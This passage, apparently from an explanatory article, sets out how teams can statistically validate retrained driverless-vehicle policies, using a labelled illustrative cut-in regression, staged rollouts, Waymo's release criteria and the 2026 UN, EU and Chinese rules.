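After 300,000 miles without a crash, the true rate could still be 10 crashes per million miles. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, put the US death rate at about one per 74 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 222 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate is no higher. If the old policy's miles can't be counted as evidence for a retrained one, the mileage count restarts at zero with every release.

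Comparing two versions takes even more driving. If their crash rates are $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level requires roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)}{(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)^2}$$

miles for each version. Telling 10 crashes per million miles from 12 takes about 43 million miles each. A fleet that drives a million miles a week would need ten months per version, by which time the team would probably have retrained the policy again. A doubling from 10 to 20 is far easier to see and takes about 2.4 million miles.

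The loss of a rare skill is even harder to detect. Suppose a data edit raises the rate of cut-in crashes from 0.5 to 1.2 per million miles and changes nothing else. The total crash rate rises from 10 to 10.7 per million miles, and detecting that increase takes about 330 million miles per version. Counting only cut-in crashes reduces this to 27 million, but the team has to know in advance to count them.

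These calculations also assume that both versions drive under the same conditions. Koopman and Widen note that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. If a fleet starts using motorways in the month it gets new weights, the change of roads could easily affect its death rate much more than the new weights do.

The assumption that crashes are independent is also doubtful. Every car in the fleet runs the same policy, so a power cut that disables traffic signals, or one bad update, can cause many crashes at once. Months of uneventful driving provide little information about the risk of such an event.

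### A worked case: recording the change and setting limits

For example, a team that runs driverless taxis might have a policy trained on a million frames. The team adds 60,000 frames of roadworks, where the current version does badly, and runs a cleaning script that deletes 4,000 frames in which images and controls look misaligned.

The team records which clips it added or deleted, which version of the script it used, and how many examples of each situation the data contained before and after. The number of cut-ins has fallen from 17 to 8. The script may have removed good recordings, because abrupt braking and steering can look like misalignment. Losing nine cut-ins may not matter, since the policy could learn the same skill from other clips, but the team now has a specific reason to worry.

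Before training, the team writes down what it expects. The policy should improve at roadworks, may get worse at handling cut-ins, and may recover less well from drift if the script also removed clips of drivers steering back into their lane. A later failure in cut-ins will then be much stronger evidence than a failure in a situation picked afterward because it looked worst.

It also sets a limit for every situation type. The collision rate in simulation may rise by at most 2 percentage points, and the upper end of the 95% interval for the change must be below that limit. Requiring only "no significant increase" would reward weak tests, because a team that trained two policies and ran ten drives would hardly ever find a significant increase.

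The stricter rule can reject an update that changes nothing. If the spread between seeds is 1 point and the team trains five policies on each version of the data, such an update passes in a given situation about 80% of the time. With a spread of 2 points, it passes only about a quarter of the time, so the team needs more training runs or has to justify a looser limit before it sees the results.

### The average improves and cut-ins get worse

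The team trains five policies on the old data and five on the new. Each drives the same 400 difficult scenarios of each type. These are invented but plausible collision rates, in percent:

| Situation | Old data | New data | 95% interval for the change | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following traffic | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.7 to −0.3 | Yes |
| Junctions | 8.0 | 5.0 | −5.2 to −0.8 | Yes |
| Roadworks | 15.0 | 6.0 | −11.9 to −6.1 | Yes |
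| Pedestrians | 5.0 | 4.0 | −2.5 to +0.5 | Yes |
| Cut-ins | 5.0 | 12.0 | +4.6 to +9.4 | No |
| Average | 7.0 | 5.6 | | |

The update lowers the average collision rate by a fifth, but collisions in cut-ins more than double. In the four other situations combined, the rate falls from 7.5% to 4.0%, so the average improves only if cut-ins make up less than a third of the events. Sending the same cars to busier motorways, where cut-ins are more common, could therefore raise the average collision rate.

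A serious argument for releasing the new policy anyway is that it has fewer total collisions on this mix, and that every week of delay leaves on the road an old policy that crashes in 15% of the difficult roadworks scenarios. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report in which Kalra and Groves argue for deploying automated vehicles as soon as they reduce total harm. Koopman and Widen object that the public is unlikely to accept a lower total if an identifiable group bears more of the risk. One of their hypothetical examples is a technology that halves road deaths but kills only children getting on or off school buses.

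The dilemma is usually less severe for a retrained policy, because the team can repair the data and train again. It could also release the update only on streets where hard cut-ins are rare. In the worked case, the team realigns the nine deleted clips, puts them back and trains five more policies. The collision rate in cut-ins is now 5.2%, and the interval for the change from the old data is −1.1 to +1.5 points. The rate in roadworks stays at 6.0%. The team repeats all the tests, because changing the dataset again could have made the policy less safe in other situations.

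Koopman and Widen describe another way an average can mislead, which they call a risk subsidy. In their example, automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the rest of the traffic, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking. The computer driver itself makes them less safe. A team that ships better emergency braking together with a retrained policy could likewise credit the policy with the braking's benefit, so it should also compare the old and retrained policies with the rest of the vehicle's software held fixed.

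### Testing the weights that will ship

The five policies show the average effect of the new data, but only one will run in the cars. The team picks that policy using the rule it chose beforehand, then converts it for the vehicle's computer. Conversion often lowers numerical precision, so the tests have to use the converted version. They also need new scenarios, because the team used the earlier ones to decide how to repair the data.

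Suppose the final network collides in 30 of 600 new cut-in scenarios, a rate of 5% with a 95% upper bound of about 7%. The team had set an absolute limit of 8%, which is how often a model of an attentive human driver collides in the same scenarios, so the network passes.

If fleet records show that cut-ins this hard occur about ten times per million miles, the formula for the crash rate gives at most

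$$e_s\,p_s = 10 \times 0.07 = 0.7$$

cut-in crashes per million miles. Showing the same thing on the road would take more than four million miles without a single such crash. The simulated result is much cheaper, but it is only as good as the match between simulated and real cut-ins. The estimate of ten per million miles has its own error as well.

If the update includes a new object detector, the team should compare the old and new detectors using the same frozen planner, because PKL also depends on the planner.

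### From silent running to the whole fleet

Next, the new policy runs silently in vehicles, receiving live sensor data and planning a path while the old policy keeps control. This can reveal slow computation, miscalibrated cameras and scenes in which the two policies disagree. It can't show what would have happened if the car had followed the new plan. Silent driving also yields few examples of rare events. At ten hard cut-ins per million miles, 100,000 silent miles would contain about one, so the team should also replay every hard cut-in in its archive.

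The first stage with the new policy in control might be 300,000 miles on familiar roads. Suppose the old policy had 10 crashes of any severity per million miles. The team would expect 3 crashes in this stage, or 6 if the new policy has doubled the rate. If the team halts the rollout at 7 crashes, it will halt by mistake about 3% of the time when the rate is unchanged, but it will catch a doubling only 39% of the time. This stage mainly limits the damage, since a doubled rate would cause about three extra crashes before the stage ends.

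A million-mile rollout that halts at 16 crashes has an 84% chance of catching a doubling of the crash rate from 10 to 20 per million miles. If the true rate has risen only to 12, the chance of a halt is 16%. The case for release therefore has to rest mainly on the earlier tests, with the rollout as a safeguard against large errors in them. The team should also investigate individual crashes, since one collision with an obvious cause can justify a halt long before the count reaches 16.

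The team keeps the old weights ready in case it has to restore them. If it changes the new weights during the rollout, even for a small fix, it repeats the tests on the exact network it now plans to release.

### What Waymo publishes about its releases

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, has described its own procedure in some detail. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria for approving a release. Some concern processes, such as cybersecurity and the tracking of known risks. Others concern driving, including these:

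- In collision avoidance testing, other road users create a conflict, and Waymo compares the outcome with that of a reference driver. Internally it uses a model of an unimpaired human who is watching the conflict. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score.
- Predicted collision risk is a rate per million miles for each level of severity, which Waymo compares with a human benchmark. The estimate combines observed collisions and near misses with simulations of how they could have turned out. Waymo also checks it for regressions against earlier releases.
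- The assessment of high-severity risk looks at scenarios with a high potential for injury, and at how often the company still discovers new ones.
- A limit on impeded progress covers improper stops, stranded cars and delays to other traffic, so a policy can't pass simply by refusing to move.

Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation. The specialists responsible for each method report on the release, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board also decides which conditions and cities the release includes, how fast the rollout proceeds and how many miles the fleet may drive. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

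Waymo takes a similar position to the one above on older evidence. It combines tests of the new version with road data from earlier approved versions, provided those data are still relevant to how the new version behaves. How much it relies on each source depends on the size of the change.

Within a scenario group, scenarios where the car does better than the reference driver offset those where it does worse. If cut-ins belonged to a large group of conflicts between vehicles, gains in the group's other scenarios could hide worse performance on cut-ins. Waymo's separate checks on specific interactions may well catch this, but an outsider can't tell from the published description.

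Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, and none of the twelve criteria specifically addresses training data. The paper covers the evaluation of a finished release but not development practice. It is also the company's own account of its practices. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how to decide that a vehicle is ready.

### Standards for the safety case

Three voluntary standards are relevant to these decisions. ISO 21448:2022 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because a policy never learned to handle a cut-in. Favarò and colleagues explain that its acceptance criteria can be numerical or qualitative. ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard. UL 4600 centers on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably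 safe, with evidence for each claim.

A safety case makes it easy to trace which claims retraining affects. In the worked case, the claim "the policy handles cut-ins" originally relies on tests of the old weights. After retraining, those tests no longer support the claim, and the 600 new scenarios replace them. The evidence for the claim "the brakes work" still applies.

In April 2026, a UN working group on AI in vehicles compiled a reading list that includes all three standards and a newer technical specification, ISO/TS 5083:2025. The list appears on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

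### The UN rules and national law in October 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must show in a safety case that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They also need a safety management system, validated virtual test environments, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use. Validated simulation matters a great deal for retraining because most of the evidence about new weights comes from simulated tests.

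The adopted text is not yet binding. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July still calls it draft Regulation No. 185. Under its governing treaty, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months, so it can't enter into force before late January 2027. A guidance document on what evidence the rules require is also unfinished. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

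The United States belongs to a separate agreement, for which the UN forum has prepared a parallel Global Technical Regulation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides through its own process whether to incorporate such rules. NHTSA has also begun updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and validation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the comment period ends in July 2027.

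*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles in the EU. Its preamble calls for documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. Evidence about the weights in use at approval is therefore not enough if the manufacturer later replaces them.

A small-series limit has capped these approvals at 1,500 registrations per vehicle type and year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) starts to lift the limit for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. Its requirements apply to individual situations, so a better average would not excuse a failure in one of them. In the direction of travel, the car has to avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle that cuts in, crosses or is in its path. The test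 scenarios place a small object behind a curve, on a ramp and in a parking space, among other positions.

China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

According to a document on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, retraining a regulated safety system creates a new version. The manufacturer has to verify, validate and assess that version again before distributing it as a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156. This rules out a fleet whose policy keeps learning on the road without new checks. An earlier UN draft resolution, from 2023, had a narrower trigger, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises as a rule that AI updates should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. That wording is hard to apply to the deletion of 4,000 frames,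 because nobody can tell whether the deletion significantly modifies the driving without retraining and testing the policy.

The rules may still change on this point. A UN paper on the risks of AI in vehicles treats data management as a separate stage. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the paper also suggests that current provisions may need review to cover the testing and updating of AI. GlobalAutoRegs reports that on 2 October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments to the new UN rules, including an emergency recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet. Such a plan would matter most if a defect in the training data had reached every car in the same update.
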